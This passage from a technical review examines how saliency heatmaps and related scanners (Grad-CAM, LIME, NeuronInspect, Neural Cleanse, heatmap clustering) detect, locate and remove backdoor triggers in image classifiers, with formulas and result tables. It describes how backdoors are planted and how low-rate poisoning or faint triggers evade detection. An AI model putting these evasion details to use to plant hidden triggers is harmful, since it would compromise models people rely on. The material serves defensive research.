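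Zhou and colleagues also tried changing only the batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using averages and variances recorded during training. Retraining just these layers with one image per class reduced the attack success rate to zero. Updating only the recorded statistics, which requires no labels, left a rate of at most 0.26%. They take this as evidence that the backdoor is hidden in these layers. The results show that changing the layers can disable the backdoor, but a network may store a backdoor in several places and stop reacting to the trigger when any one of them changes.

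The repair also worked against four attacks with less visible triggers. In those tests, the researchers themselves made the triggered images used for retraining, so the results don't show whether Grad-CAM or CETF could have found the triggers.

An attack success rate of zero after repair does not prove that the backdoor is gone. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that networks trained to ignore a known trigger can still react to other patterns that activate the same backdoor.

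### Heatmaps in other purification methods

May and colleagues also treated the most important region differently, but without cutting it out. Their method, Sancdifi, finds this region with RISE, which hides random parts of the image and needs no access to the network's internals. Sancdifi selects the most important 5% of pixels for each of the network's five most likely classes and adds heavy noise to them. A diffusion model, trained to turn noisy pictures back into clean ones, then restores these pixels. A second, lighter pass treats the rest of the image.

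On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, heavy noise over the whole picture, applied without the heatmap, reduced the attack success rate to zero but lowered accuracy on clean images by 47 percentage points. With the heatmap, the attack success rate was 1% and accuracy fell by 10 points. The heatmap mainly protected the rest of the picture, since the noise could destroy the trigger without it.

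More recent work either uses heatmaps in a similar supporting role or doesn't use them. Abbasi and colleagues recommend using methods like Februus as one layer in a series of defences and inspecting more closely any model that these methods flag. *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (2025) describes a repair method for image generators, not classifiers. The method maps the trigger's influence and concentrates the correction on regions where that influence exceeds a threshold.

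Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's system repaints one segment at a time instead of using a heatmap. It reduced the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 97.94% to 3.77%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 91.89% to 85.83%. Repainting can be slow because a diffusion model takes about 5.87 seconds each time, although a simpler algorithm takes 0.02 seconds. Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) do not look for the trigger at all in *SemPurify*.

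### What a low attack success rate proves

A low attack success rate after removal shows that the defence disrupted the trigger, but a defence can do that without locating the trigger accurately. ShrinkPad, for example, shrinks each picture and pads the edges without searching for a trigger. In tests by May and colleagues on a ResNet-50, it left the same 11% attack success rate as Februus and lowered accuracy by one point instead of 13. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy reduced the success rate of a blended trigger from 100% to 6.13% by repainting segments of the image, even though no segment contains the whole of such a trigger.

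Removing a small area gives better evidence of the trigger's location than changing the whole image. The black squares on the ResNet-18 missed the trigger and left the attack as strong as before, so covering a small area at random is unlikely to stop an attack. If removing an area of that size does stop one, the area probably included at least part of the trigger, though it may have missed half of it or included much of the background.

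A defence can also stop attacks by ruining the image. In one of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's comparisons, a rival method reduced attack success to 6.37%, but the network then classified only 16.33% of clean images correctly. A better measure is the share of triggered images that regain their correct class, and Februus did very well on it in its designers' tests. This measure still does not show how accurate the heatmap was, because a generator can repair the damage from a cut that is too large, and a network can classify an image correctly even when the cut leaves a harmless piece of the trigger behind.

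## Searching a model or its training data without a known triggered image

Someone who has downloaded a model and has only clean images to test it with can't use Grad-CAM in the ordinary way. Grad-CAM explains one image at a time, multiplying each feature map's weight by the map's activity on that image. In the 4×4 example of the dog with a sticker, the trigger map has a weight of 8/16 for the target class whether or not the sticker is there. Without the sticker, the map is zero everywhere, so it adds nothing to the heatmap. Some trained networks produce heat where the trigger would have been, but a defender can't rely on this.

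Three published methods search a model or its training data using saliency techniques other than Grad-CAM. NeuronInspect uses pixel gradients, input-agnostic saliency mapping builds a new image from averaged gradients, and heatmap clustering uses layer-wise relevance propagation.

### Reconstructing a trigger for every class

Model-scanning methods are usually compared with Neural Cleanse, which does not use saliency. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues reason that a backdoor lets a small patch move any image into the target class, while moving every image into an ordinary class should take a much larger change. They therefore search for the smallest patch that works for each class and check whether one class needs a suspiciously small one.

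A candidate trigger consists of a colour pattern $\Delta$ and a grid of opacities $m$ between 0 and 1. Adding it to a clean image $x$ gives:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

For each class $t$, the search looks for the pattern and opacities that minimise

$$\ell(t, f(x')) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}$$

over the clean images. The first term is the classifier's error if $t$ were the right answer, and the second is the size of the trigger. The software adjusts $\lambda$ so that more than 99% of the clean images switch to class $t$.

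An outlier test then compares the sizes. Suppose five classes need triggers of size 50, 52, 48, 51 and 20. The median is 50, and the distances from it are 0, 2, 2, 1 and 30, which have a median of 2. Multiplying this second median by a standard constant, 1.4826, gives a typical spread of 2.97. The anomaly index is a class's distance divided by this spread, so the last class has an index of 30/2.97, or about 10. Neural Cleanse flags any class with an unusually small trigger and an index above 2.

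All six backdoored networks in the original tests had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. In two of the backdoored networks, the method also flagged classes that were not backdoor targets, including 23 classes in a network trained on 1,283 people's faces.

The reconstructed trigger may look different from the attacker's. For one face network, the original trigger had a size of 3,481, while the reconstruction had a size of only 311 and was in a different part of the picture. The reconstructions still fooled every network at least 97.5% of the time. The search therefore demonstrates a working shortcut, which is stronger evidence than a hot spot on a heatmap.

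Neural Cleanse has trouble with large triggers, with models that contain many backdoors, and with triggers that work on only some classes. It is also slow. Searching the face recognition network with 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 hours by stopping the full search early, then continuing it for only the most suspicious classes and a random sample of the others.

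### NeuronInspect: heatmaps of clean images for every class

Huang and colleagues designed NeuronInspect to avoid this search. It takes a few clean images and draws a heatmap of each one for every class the model can predict. It then looks for a class whose heatmaps differ from the rest.

The heatmap is the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels:

$$M = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x}$$

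Huang and colleagues used the usual method but discarded negative gradients during backpropagation, so that the heatmap shows only what would raise the score.

A pixel gradient estimates how the score would respond if the pixel changed, so an empty corner can have a large gradient if something placed there would raise the target class's score. Grad-CAM highlights a region only if a feature map is already active there. The advantage of pixel gradients is limited because a filter that is completely inactive on a clean image usually passes no gradient back to the pixels.

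NeuronInspect computes three numbers for each class:

$$f_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_{i,j} |M_{ij}|$$

$$f_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{i,j} |(M * L)_{ij}|$$

$$f_{\text{persistent}} = \sum_{i,j} \big(T(M_1) \oplus \dots \oplus T(M_k)\big)_{ij}$$

The first is the total heat. The second uses a Laplacian filter $L$, which compares each pixel with its neighbours, so its value is higher when the heat is scattered than when it forms an even patch. For the third, $T$ marks each pixel as hot or cold, and $\oplus$ (exclusive or) compares the heatmaps of $k$ images. With two images, the third is the number of pixels that are hot in only one heatmap.

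The target class should have low values on all three, because its heat should be confined to one compact patch that stays in the same place whatever the image shows. NeuronInspect computes a weighted sum of the three values for each class and looks for an unusually low total, using the same kind of outlier test as Neural Cleanse.

On handwritten digits, it identified the target class in all four backdoored networks, with triggers from a single pixel to a 4×4 square. The anomaly index was between 3.64 and 6.67, compared with 1.77 for a clean network. The test on German traffic signs was larger, with two trigger patterns, two positions and five sizes:

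| Trigger size in pixels | NeuronInspect: correct / index | Neural Cleanse: correct / index |
|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 4 of 4 / 3.04–3.21 | 3 of 4 / 2.43–2.82 |
| 8×8 | 4 of 4 / 3.75–4.03 | 4 of 4 / 2.59–2.97 |
| 10×10 | 4 of 4 / 3.79–4.02 | 4 of 4 / 2.11–2.88 |
| 12×12 | 4 of 4 / 3.67–3.80 | 0 of 4 / 1.77–2.44 |
| 14×14 | 4 of 4 / 3.54–3.66 | 0 of 4 / 1.42–1.89 |

A result counts as correct here if the method flagged the target class and no other. Almost all of the difference comes from large triggers, because Neural Cleanse struggles to reconstruct them and NeuronInspect doesn't need to. Wang and colleagues had reported a slightly higher limit for Neural Cleanse, their own method, just beyond 14×14 pixels on the same kind of signs.

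NeuronInspect took 54 seconds on the traffic-sign network, compared with 557 for Neural Cleanse. It also detected a faint trigger that covered the whole image, though its index of 2.24 was only just above the threshold. Neural Cleanse's index was 1.44.

The method may not do as well on an unfamiliar model, because its result depends on how it weights the three numbers. In one test, the three together gave an index of 4.03. Total heat alone gave 1.73 and smoothness alone gave 1.36, both too low to raise an alarm. Persistence alone gave 2.9 but also flagged two clean classes. Huang and colleagues used different weights for each dataset. For both digits and traffic signs, they weighted persistence ten times as heavily as total heat. They also weighted smoothness ten times as heavily as total heat for digits, but equally for traffic signs. A defender with a single model of unknown status has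 no obvious way to choose these weights.

The published results also include only one clean network per dataset. Both had an index below the threshold of 2, but one reached 1.77, and two networks are far too few to estimate a false positive rate.

### A picture of what the model associates with a class

Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking interpretation*, argue that a heatmap of a single image is the wrong tool when nobody knows whether the image contains a trigger. Their input-agnostic saliency mapping produces a picture of the patterns that a model associates with a class. It starts with a black image, the first version of a pattern $\nu$, and repeats these steps 650 times:

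1. Draw 128 images and subtract the current pattern from each.
2. Compute how each altered image would have to change to look more like the chosen class to the network, and average the results.
3. Move the pattern in that direction or the opposite one, whichever makes the network assign more of the images to the class.
4. Shrink the pattern if it has grown too strong:

$$\nu \leftarrow \nu \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{\eta}{\|\nu\|_2}\right)$$

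Here $\|\nu\|_2$ is the overall strength of the pattern and $\eta$ is its limit, set to 30. Without the limit, a few influential pixels could produce the whole effect, and the result would be meaningless to a person. Averaging over many images removes whatever is specific to one image and keeps whatever pushes all of them towards the class, as a universal trigger should.

A second stage removes noise from the picture by suppressing parts that barely activate the network's convolutional layers. It borrows the use of activations from Grad-CAM, but only for this purpose.

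Akhtar and Jalwana tested the idea on three backdoored VGG-16 networks trained on ImageNet. The pictures for the target class contained recognisable traces of the trigger. In their published example, a Nike logo made the network classify images as "castle", and the pictures for "castle" showed traces of the logo. A sportswear logo is unexpected in a castle, so a person looking at the pictures can tell that something is wrong and roughly what the trigger is.

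They caution that their study does not cover invisible triggers, and they present it as an illustration of what the method can do. They give no detection rate and did not test whether people who don't know the trigger would notice the trace.

The method is also slow, at about 19 minutes per picture for VGG-16. Making one picture for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take about 13 days on a single graphics card. The method is more like Neural Cleanse than a heatmap, since it and Neural Cleanse both search for a pattern that pushes many images into one class. Neural Cleanse compares the sizes of these patterns automatically, but with this method a person has to look at them.

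### Sorting poisoned training images by their heatmaps

Having the training data helps a defender because it may contain the triggered images, but the defender must still find them among thousands of others. Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022), in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, assume that the defender has already found a suspicious class and needs to separate its poisoned images from its clean ones.

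They built on activation clustering, a method introduced in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018). It runs the images of one class through the network, records the activity of a hidden layer and splits the images into two groups according to how similar their activity is. If the network classifies clean images by the object and poisoned ones by the trigger, they should end up in different groups.

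Heatmap clustering replaces the activations with heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique starts with the class score and hands it back through the network one layer at a time, dividing it among the neurons that contributed. The total stays the same in every layer:

$$y^c = \sum_d R_d^{(l+1)} = \sum_d R_d^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

$R_d^{(l)}$ is the share that neuron $d$ in layer $l$ receives. The shares in the first layer form a pixel heatmap much finer than Grad-CAM's. Schulth and colleagues kept the pixels that made up 99% of the total.

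They also changed the clustering to measure similarity with the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares how the heat is arranged within each heatmap. Shifting or rotating a pattern doesn't change this distance, whereas a pixel-by-pixel comparison would make the same sticker look different whenever it moved.

In their main test, they put a yellow-green 3×3 sticker on German 50 km/h signs, at varying positions, and labelled them as 80 km/h signs. The attack success rate was 100% at every level of poisoning. The table shows the share of poisoned images that each method found and the share of clean images that it correctly left alone:

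| Poisoned share of the class | Activation clustering: found / left alone | Heatmap clustering: found / left alone |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 90.8% / 96.7% | 99.9% / 100% |
| 15% | 99.3% / 72.5% | 100% / 100% |
| 10% | 96.2% / 86.2% | 92.9% / 100% |
| 5% | 20.7% / 59.9% | 90.8% / 99.9% |
| 2% | 0% / 54.0% | 0% / 53.9% |

Heatmap clustering was clearly better when 5% of the class was poisoned, and it almost never discarded clean images until the poisoned share fell to 2%. At 2%, both methods split the clean images roughly in half and put all the poisoned ones in the half they labeled clean. Splitting a class into two groups works only if the poisoned images are numerous or distinctive enough to form one of them. An attacker who needs to poison only 2% of one class can therefore evade both methods.

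Heatmap clustering and activation clustering performed more similarly on clean-label attacks. At 5% poisoning, heatmap clustering found 96.3% of the poisoned images and activation clustering found 84.2%. Schulth and colleagues repeated the clean-label test ten times at 15% and 33% poisoning with different images and trigger positions, and the results of heatmap clustering varied much less from run to run than those of activation clustering.

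Heatmap clustering's advantage over activation clustering shrank when the sticker became fainter. At the second-lowest strength, where the attack still worked on 78% of test images, heatmap clustering found 74.1% of the poisoned images and activation clustering found 90.4%. Heatmap clustering still raised fewer false alarms, but its overall accuracy was slightly lower. This contradicts the paper's summary, which describes heatmap clustering as consistently better.

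It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the heatmaps, because the two methods differed in their distance measure as well as their input. Heatmap clustering used a measure that ignores position, which should help a great deal when the sticker moves around. That measure also makes it much slower, so Schulth and colleagues suggest using activation clustering as a first check. They tested one small network with about a million weights.

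### What the defender needs and what the results show

| Method | Needed besides the model | Result | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronInspect | A few clean images and suitable weights | A suspected target class | 24 backdoored and 2 clean networks |
| Input-agnostic saliency mapping | A varied set of images and a person to inspect the pictures | A picture for each class, perhaps with a trace of the trigger | 3 backdoored networks |
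| Heatmap clustering | The training images and a suspicious class | A list of suspected poisoned images | One small network design, several kinds of poisoning |

The methods could work in sequence. NeuronInspect could identify a suspicious class, and heatmap clustering could then search that class for poisoned images. Any it found would provide the starting point that Schulth and colleagues assume is available, and Grad-CAM could highlight the triggers in them. But if NeuronInspect identified the wrong class, the later steps would be useless.

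### Model scanning in 2025 and 2026

Saliency features play little part in recent large tests on image classifiers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a research programme in which the US intelligence agency IARPA had teams look for backdoors in collections of models. It describes trigger reconstruction, which Neural Cleanse uses, as "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition. In five rounds on image classifiers, the best reported AUROC for these methods was between 0.86 and 0.93.

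Newer versions are also much faster. K-Arm, for example, concentrates on the classes that look most promising instead of completing a search for each, which cuts scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with older methods. This removes much of NeuronInspect's speed advantage.

Saliency worked well elsewhere in the programme. One team trained a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones by their saliency scores and reached an AUROC of up to 0.99 on models that detect malicious PDF files. Another team used gradients similarly on software agents that move around a simulated world, and reached 0.99 and 0.98. Both teams learned from collections of models already labelled as clean or backdoored, which someone with one downloaded model lacks. Reese and colleagues add that saliency may not suit tasks such as object detection, where triggers usually do not produce clear anomalies.

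*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) describes a scanner that tests a model on images unlike anything in its training data, because a backdoored model is more likely than a clean one to process them as if they resembled that data. The paper reports that earlier scanners did much worse on backdoored models that had also been trained to resist small changes in the input.

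*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents DFBScanner, which checks a model without running any images. It examines only the weights and constants of the last layer, where training tends to leave unusual values for the target class. On 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers, it had a true positive rate of 97.17% and a false positive rate of 0.95%, and took about a thousandth of a second per model. It needs example models to set its thresholds, and Yu and colleagues used 864 backdoored and 160 clean ones.

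Neural Cleanse scored 45.33% and 13.81% on the same collection. It worked well on simple patches but missed most of the more complex triggers. NeuronInspect's lead over Neural Cleanse is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against the newer scanners. The comparison covers seven other detectors, none of which uses saliency heatmaps.

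## How accurately heatmaps locate triggers whose position is known

Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves can make as many triggered images as they like, and they know where the trigger is in each one. They can therefore measure how accurately a heatmap locates it.

Planting a trigger lets researchers check whether a heatmap marks the part of the picture that changed the network's output. Ordinary photographs don't allow this check, because if a heatmap for "dog" highlights the ears, nobody can be sure that the network used the ears and not the muzzle. With a planted trigger, the researcher has two copies of a picture that differ only in the trigger. If the network classifies the clean copy as "dog" and the other as the target class, the trigger caused the change, and a heatmap for the target class should mark it. Lin, Lee and Celik (2021) built a scoring method on this comparison in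 *What Do You See?*

### Overlap and recovery

Let $B$ be the area of the trigger and $B'$ the region that the heatmap highlights. The intersection over union, called the overlap below, is the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap B'|}{|B \cup B'|}$$

It is 1 if the two regions are identical and 0 if they do not touch.

The overlap can be low even when the heatmap highlights the whole trigger. In a 224×224-pixel image with a 7×7 heatmap, each heatmap cell covers 32×32 pixels. If a 20×20-pixel trigger lies inside one cell and the heatmap highlights only that cell, the overlap is 400/1,024, or 0.39. If the trigger lies where four cells meet and the heatmap highlights all four, the overlap is 400/4,096, or 0.10. A highlighted region of 10×10 pixels inside the trigger would score 0.25, which is higher than the four-cell region's score, although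 it covers only a quarter of the trigger.

The recovering rate measures whether the highlighted region contained what the network needed. The researcher replaces the pixels in that region with those from the picture before the trigger was there, then runs the backdoored network $F$ again. The rate is the share of the $N$ restored pictures $\hat{x}_i$ that get their true label $y_i$:

$$\text{RR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[F(\hat{x}_i) = y_i\big]$$

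The term in the sum is 1 if the label is right and 0 otherwise.

This measure has the opposite weakness, because a heatmap that highlighted the whole picture would restore the original image and get a perfect recovering rate, even though its overlap with a 20×20 trigger would be 0.008. The restoration also uses the original pixels, which a defender does not have, so a system that has to generate the missing content will usually do worse with the same region.

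### Seven methods on 36 backdoored networks

Lin and colleagues planted backdoors in 36 VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet networks trained on ImageNet. Half of the networks had a single target class and a grey square as the trigger. The square was 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide and sat in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other 18 networks had eight triggers each, which differed in texture, colour or shape, each with its own target class.

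For each network, the researchers drew 100 ImageNet test images and used those that the network classified correctly without the trigger and assigned to the target class with it. They turned each heatmap into a region by running an edge detector over it and drawing the smallest rectangle that contained all the edges. These are the results for Grad-CAM on the networks with one target class, with the overlap before the slash and the recovering rate after it:

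| Network | Trigger position | 20×20 pixels | 40×40 pixels | 60×60 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Corner | 0.26 / 0.63 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.22 / 0.24 |
| VGG-16 | Random | 0.23 / 0.51 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.23 / 0.22 |
| ResNet-50 | Corner | 0.16 / 1.00 | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.74 / 0.92 |
| ResNet-50 | Random | 0.17 / 0.97 | 0.63 / 0.91 | 0.40 / 0.47 |
| AlexNet | Corner | 0.35 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.63 | 0.18 / 0.57 |
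| AlexNet | Random | 0.02 / 0.44 | 0.26 / 0.61 | 0.15 / 0.40 |

On the ResNet-50 with a small trigger in the corner, restoring the highlighted region corrected every image, even though the region's overlap with the trigger was only 0.16. On the AlexNet with a small trigger at a random position, the overlap was almost zero, and restoring the region corrected fewer than half of the images.

The other six methods were plain gradients, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM, occlusion, feature ablation and LIME. Feature ablation divides the picture into groups of pixels and disturbs one group at a time. LIME hides different combinations of parts, records the network's answers and fits a simple weighted sum to them. Averaging the published figures for the single-target networks gives:

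| Method | Overlap, all networks | Recovering rate, all networks | Recovering rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LIME | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Grad-CAM had the lowest overlap of the seven methods and nearly the lowest recovering rate, but on ResNet-50 it recovered as many images as any other method. The experiment therefore doesn't support a general claim that Grad-CAM does or doesn't find triggers.

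### Why the network makes such a difference

According to Lin and colleagues, Grad-CAM's region on ResNet-50 covered the entire trigger, while on VGG-16 and AlexNet it was often a small patch inside the trigger. This difference can greatly affect the recovering rate even when the overlap is nearly the same. In the table, the 20×20 corner trigger on ResNet-50 has an overlap of 0.16 and a recovering rate of 1.00, while the 40×40 corner trigger on VGG-16 has an overlap of 0.17 and a recovering rate of 0.13.

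The sizes of the regions can be estimated from the overlaps. If the ResNet-50 region contains the whole 20×20 trigger, an overlap of 0.16 means the region has about 2,500 pixels, so it is roughly 50 pixels wide. For the 40×40 trigger, the same calculation gives a width of about 52 pixels. The region hardly grew, and the overlap rose mainly because the larger trigger filled more of it. If the VGG-16 region lies inside its 40×40 trigger, it has only about 270 pixels, close to the size of one cell in VGG-16's 14×14 grid. Removing the region would leave more than four fifths of the trigger in place.

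Part of the difference may come from ResNet-50's coarser grid, whose large cells are more likely to cover a small trigger. ResNet-50 also ends in average pooling, while VGG-16 and AlexNet end in several fully connected layers, where averaging the gradients can understate a trigger's effect. The experiment did not separate these causes. Plain gradients also did badly on VGG-16 when the trigger was large, because they marked only the area around its edges.

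The two measures disagreed even more clearly in the networks with eight triggers. Grad-CAM had a lower average overlap on ResNet-50 (0.22) than on VGG-16 (0.39), but a higher recovering rate (0.91 versus 0.74). On the AlexNet with textured corner triggers, Grad-CAM had an overlap of 0.45, its highest on any AlexNet, but a recovering rate of only 0.18.

Some of these figures come from very few images. For differently shaped triggers at random positions, all seven recovering rates on VGG-16 are multiples of a quarter, and all seven on ResNet-50 are multiples of a seventh. This suggests that only about four images met the conditions for the test on VGG-16, and about seven on ResNet-50.

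### LIME's higher recovering rate

LIME had the best recovering rate on 8 of the 18 single-target networks and on 14 of the 18 networks with eight triggers, where its rate was often 1.00. Lin and colleagues found that the region LIME highlighted sometimes matched the trigger exactly. The experiment probably suited LIME, because it normally divides a picture along visible edges before hiding its parts, which makes a crisp square easy to separate from a photograph.

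LIME's overlap for the differently shaped triggers was only 0.13 to 0.18, while its recovering rate for them was mostly 0.97 or higher. The regions it highlighted are useful for removing a trigger but give little information about its outline.

LIME, occlusion and feature ablation were slower than the four gradient methods. Feature ablation, the slowest of the seven, took more than 75 seconds per picture on VGG-16.

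### One rectangle around every edge

Drawing a single rectangle around all the edges in a heatmap can give an accurate heatmap a low overlap score. Suppose a heatmap outlines a 20×20 corner trigger perfectly but also has a tiny warm spot in the centre of a 224×224 image. The rectangle then extends from the corner to the centre, 112 pixels each way, and the overlap falls from 1 to 0.03. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot handle several triggers because it draws only one rectangle, and they suggest an object detector that draws several.

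*Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* (Ya, Li and colleagues, 2024) changed the scoring in three ways. It dropped the rectangle and compared the highlighted pixels with the trigger directly. It selected the $M$ hottest pixels, where $M$ is the number of pixels in the trigger, instead of using a fixed threshold, which selects a different amount of each picture. It also took absolute values of the gradients for every method, whereas the original evaluation had done so only for some. The change to the threshold had the largest effect.

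They tested both versions on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, with two trigger patterns, each in the corner or at a random position. The table gives the lowest and highest overlap across these four cases:

| Method | CIFAR-10, original scoring | CIFAR-10, revised | Signs, original scoring | Signs, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.011–0.058 | 0.000–0.005 | 0.000–0.102 | 0.000–0.012 |
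| Plain gradient | 0.065–0.306 | 0.212–0.346 | 0.190–0.519 | 0.087–0.344 |
| Occlusion | 0.314–0.437 | 0.537–0.928 | 0.306–0.549 | 0.635–1.000 |
| LIME | 0.002–0.184 | 0.964–0.991 | 0.006–0.087 | 0.879–1.000 |

Changing only the scoring took LIME from nearly useless to nearly perfect. Any ranking of saliency methods by overlap therefore depends heavily on how researchers turn a heatmap into a region. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024) similarly lists heatmap processing and the choice of which prediction to explain among the factors that make such evaluations unreliable.

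Grad-CAM did badly under both versions. In later experiments the same researchers used a 3×3-pixel trigger on images 32 pixels wide. Nine pixels chosen at random would have an overlap of about 0.004 with such a trigger, so values near zero mean the hottest pixels were on the trigger no more often than they would be by chance.

The coarse grid is a likely cause. The usual version of ResNet-18 for such small images ends in a 4×4 grid, with cells eight pixels wide, so a heatmap can highlight the right cell while its nine brightest pixels miss a 3×3 trigger entirely. Taking absolute values may also hurt Grad-CAM's scores, because the method is meant to discard evidence against the class. These scores show that Grad-CAM cannot outline a tiny trigger on a tiny image, but they don't show whether a larger region around the hottest point would have covered the trigger.

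### When the network has learned a different trigger

All these scores assume that the network uses the whole trigger and nothing else. Ya and colleagues tested this by searching each backdoored network 1,000 times, from random starting points, for other patterns that produced the target class. Many of these patterns were far from the original trigger's position, and some worked better than the original. A network may also have learned only part of the trigger, in which case a heatmap that correctly marked just that part would have a low overlap.

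When the researchers used these other patterns as triggers, LIME's overlap on CIFAR-10 fell from above 0.96 to between 0.07 and 0.31, while Grad-CAM's stayed below 0.04.

To get a more trustworthy correct answer, they trained networks that react only to the intended trigger. Each training step has two parts:

1. A search finds the pattern that most effectively produces the target class while overlapping little with the intended trigger.
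2. The network then learns to give the correct label for images with that pattern, the target label for images with the intended trigger, and the correct label for clean images.

The training tied the backdoor to one place. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse found many patterns that worked as triggers in an ordinary backdoored network, but only 42.2% of them overlapped enough with the original trigger to count as the same one. In the specially trained network, all the patterns it found did. The training also lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.73% to 78.33%, which matters little for a network used only to test heatmaps.

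On the new networks, LIME still ranked first, occlusion second and feature ablation third on both datasets. Grad-CAM ranked last on CIFAR-10 and tied for last with Guided Grad-CAM on the sign dataset. Grad-CAM's poor overlap was therefore not just a result of networks learning the wrong trigger.

### Heatmaps against an edge detector

A planted trigger is often the most conspicuous thing in the picture, so a method could score well by highlighting strong edges without using the network. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared 16 saliency methods with a simple edge detector.

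In one study, researchers planted backdoors in a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 by adding a patch to one in 3,000 training images. The patches showed objects such as a smiley or a clownfish, measured 64×64 pixels on a 224-pixel image and appeared at random positions. The researchers blurred the patches' edges so that the networks could not simply learn to detect a sharp outline. On the ResNet-50, the four patch triggers had success rates between 92.0% and 98.0%.

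One test measured the correlation between the heatmap for each of 100 triggered images and a map with ones on the patch and zeros elsewhere. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship. The calculation uses every value in the heatmap, so it doesn't require a threshold.

Only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. Plain gradients, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling were slightly better than it on average. The remaining ten methods, including Guided Grad-CAM, did not beat it on average. Casper and colleagues did not test plain Grad-CAM, and Guided Grad-CAM is a poor substitute here because its heatmaps consist mostly of thin lines, which correlate weakly with a solid square even if they lie in the right place.

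The edge detector is still an important comparison, because Lin and colleagues did not include one. Of the seven methods they tested, Guided Grad-CAM had the highest average overlap, at 0.51, but nobody knows what an edge detector would have scored on the same grey squares.

The two studies also disagree about occlusion. Lin and colleagues found that it did badly with large triggers at random positions. On VGG-16, a 60×60 trigger gave an overlap of 0.10 and a recovering rate of 0.09. They attribute this to occlusion moving its window in fixed steps, which may not line up with the trigger. Casper and colleagues also placed patches of nearly the same size at random, so the difference may come from the window settings or from the scoring. A single warm spot in the wrong place can badly distort a bounding rectangle but hardly changes a correlation.

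Casper and colleagues tested the saliency methods under favourable conditions, using images that contained the trigger. They argue that methods that construct pictures of what the network reacts to would be better for finding an unknown fault. But when they tested nine such methods in a survey of 1,000 people, none helped more than half of the participants pick the right trigger from eight options.

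### Convolutional networks and transformers

Subramanya and colleagues, who covered the hottest point of each heatmap with a black square, also calculated the overlap between that square and the trigger. Their triggers were hidden, meaning that they never appeared in the training images. The trigger and the black square both measured 30×30 pixels:

| Network | Overlap | Attack success, before / after covering | Accuracy on clean images, before / after |
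|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.19 | 55.0% / 49.0% | 71.59% / 58.95% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.07 | 41.8% / 42.6% | 66.67% / 55.37% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.04 | 34.8% / 37.2% | 73.94% / 63.53% |
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 61.4% / 16.4% | 79.04% / 76.94% |
| PatchConv | 0.27 | 38.4% / 14.4% | 80.26% / 76.00% |
| CaiT | 0.66 | 83.9% / 31.0% | 85.30% / 74.20% |

The last three networks are vision transformers. The two squares are the same size, so their overlap depends only on their relative position. Two 30×30 squares offset by six pixels in each direction have an overlap of 0.47, so ViT-Base's score is good. The two ResNets' scores mean that the black square usually missed the trigger entirely.

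The researchers used Grad-CAM only for the convolutional networks. For the transformers, they used GradRollout, which multiplies the network's attention weights by the gradients of the class score and averages the result over the attention heads. The comparison therefore varies both the network and the heatmap method, and it does not measure how Grad-CAM would perform on a transformer.

Lin and colleagues found that for ResNet-50, with visible triggers and changed labels in the training data, restoring the region Grad-CAM highlighted corrected more than 90% of the images in five of six cases. By contrast, covering the hottest point did not help at all when the triggers were hidden. This is further evidence that the attack caused the failure, rather than a general limitation of convolutional networks.

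Covering the trigger usually restored the correct answer on the transformers. The share of triggered images classified correctly rose from 21.4% to 66.0% for ViT-Base and from 5.8% to 56.8% for CaiT. The defender needed a rough idea of the trigger's size. The black square worked best at 30 pixels wide, the width of the trigger, although almost every size tested from 10 to 70 pixels was better than no defence. Covering the hottest part of images during training also reduced the remaining attack success on ViT-Base from 16.4% to 12.6% and recovered some of the lost accuracy.

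A higher overlap did not always mean a better defence. CaiT had the highest overlap but also the most attacks that still succeeded after the defence, partly because the attack on it was much stronger to begin with. PatchConv's overlap was less than half of CaiT's, but covering the hottest point stopped about 63% of the successful attacks on each model.

### Triggers with a decoy beside them

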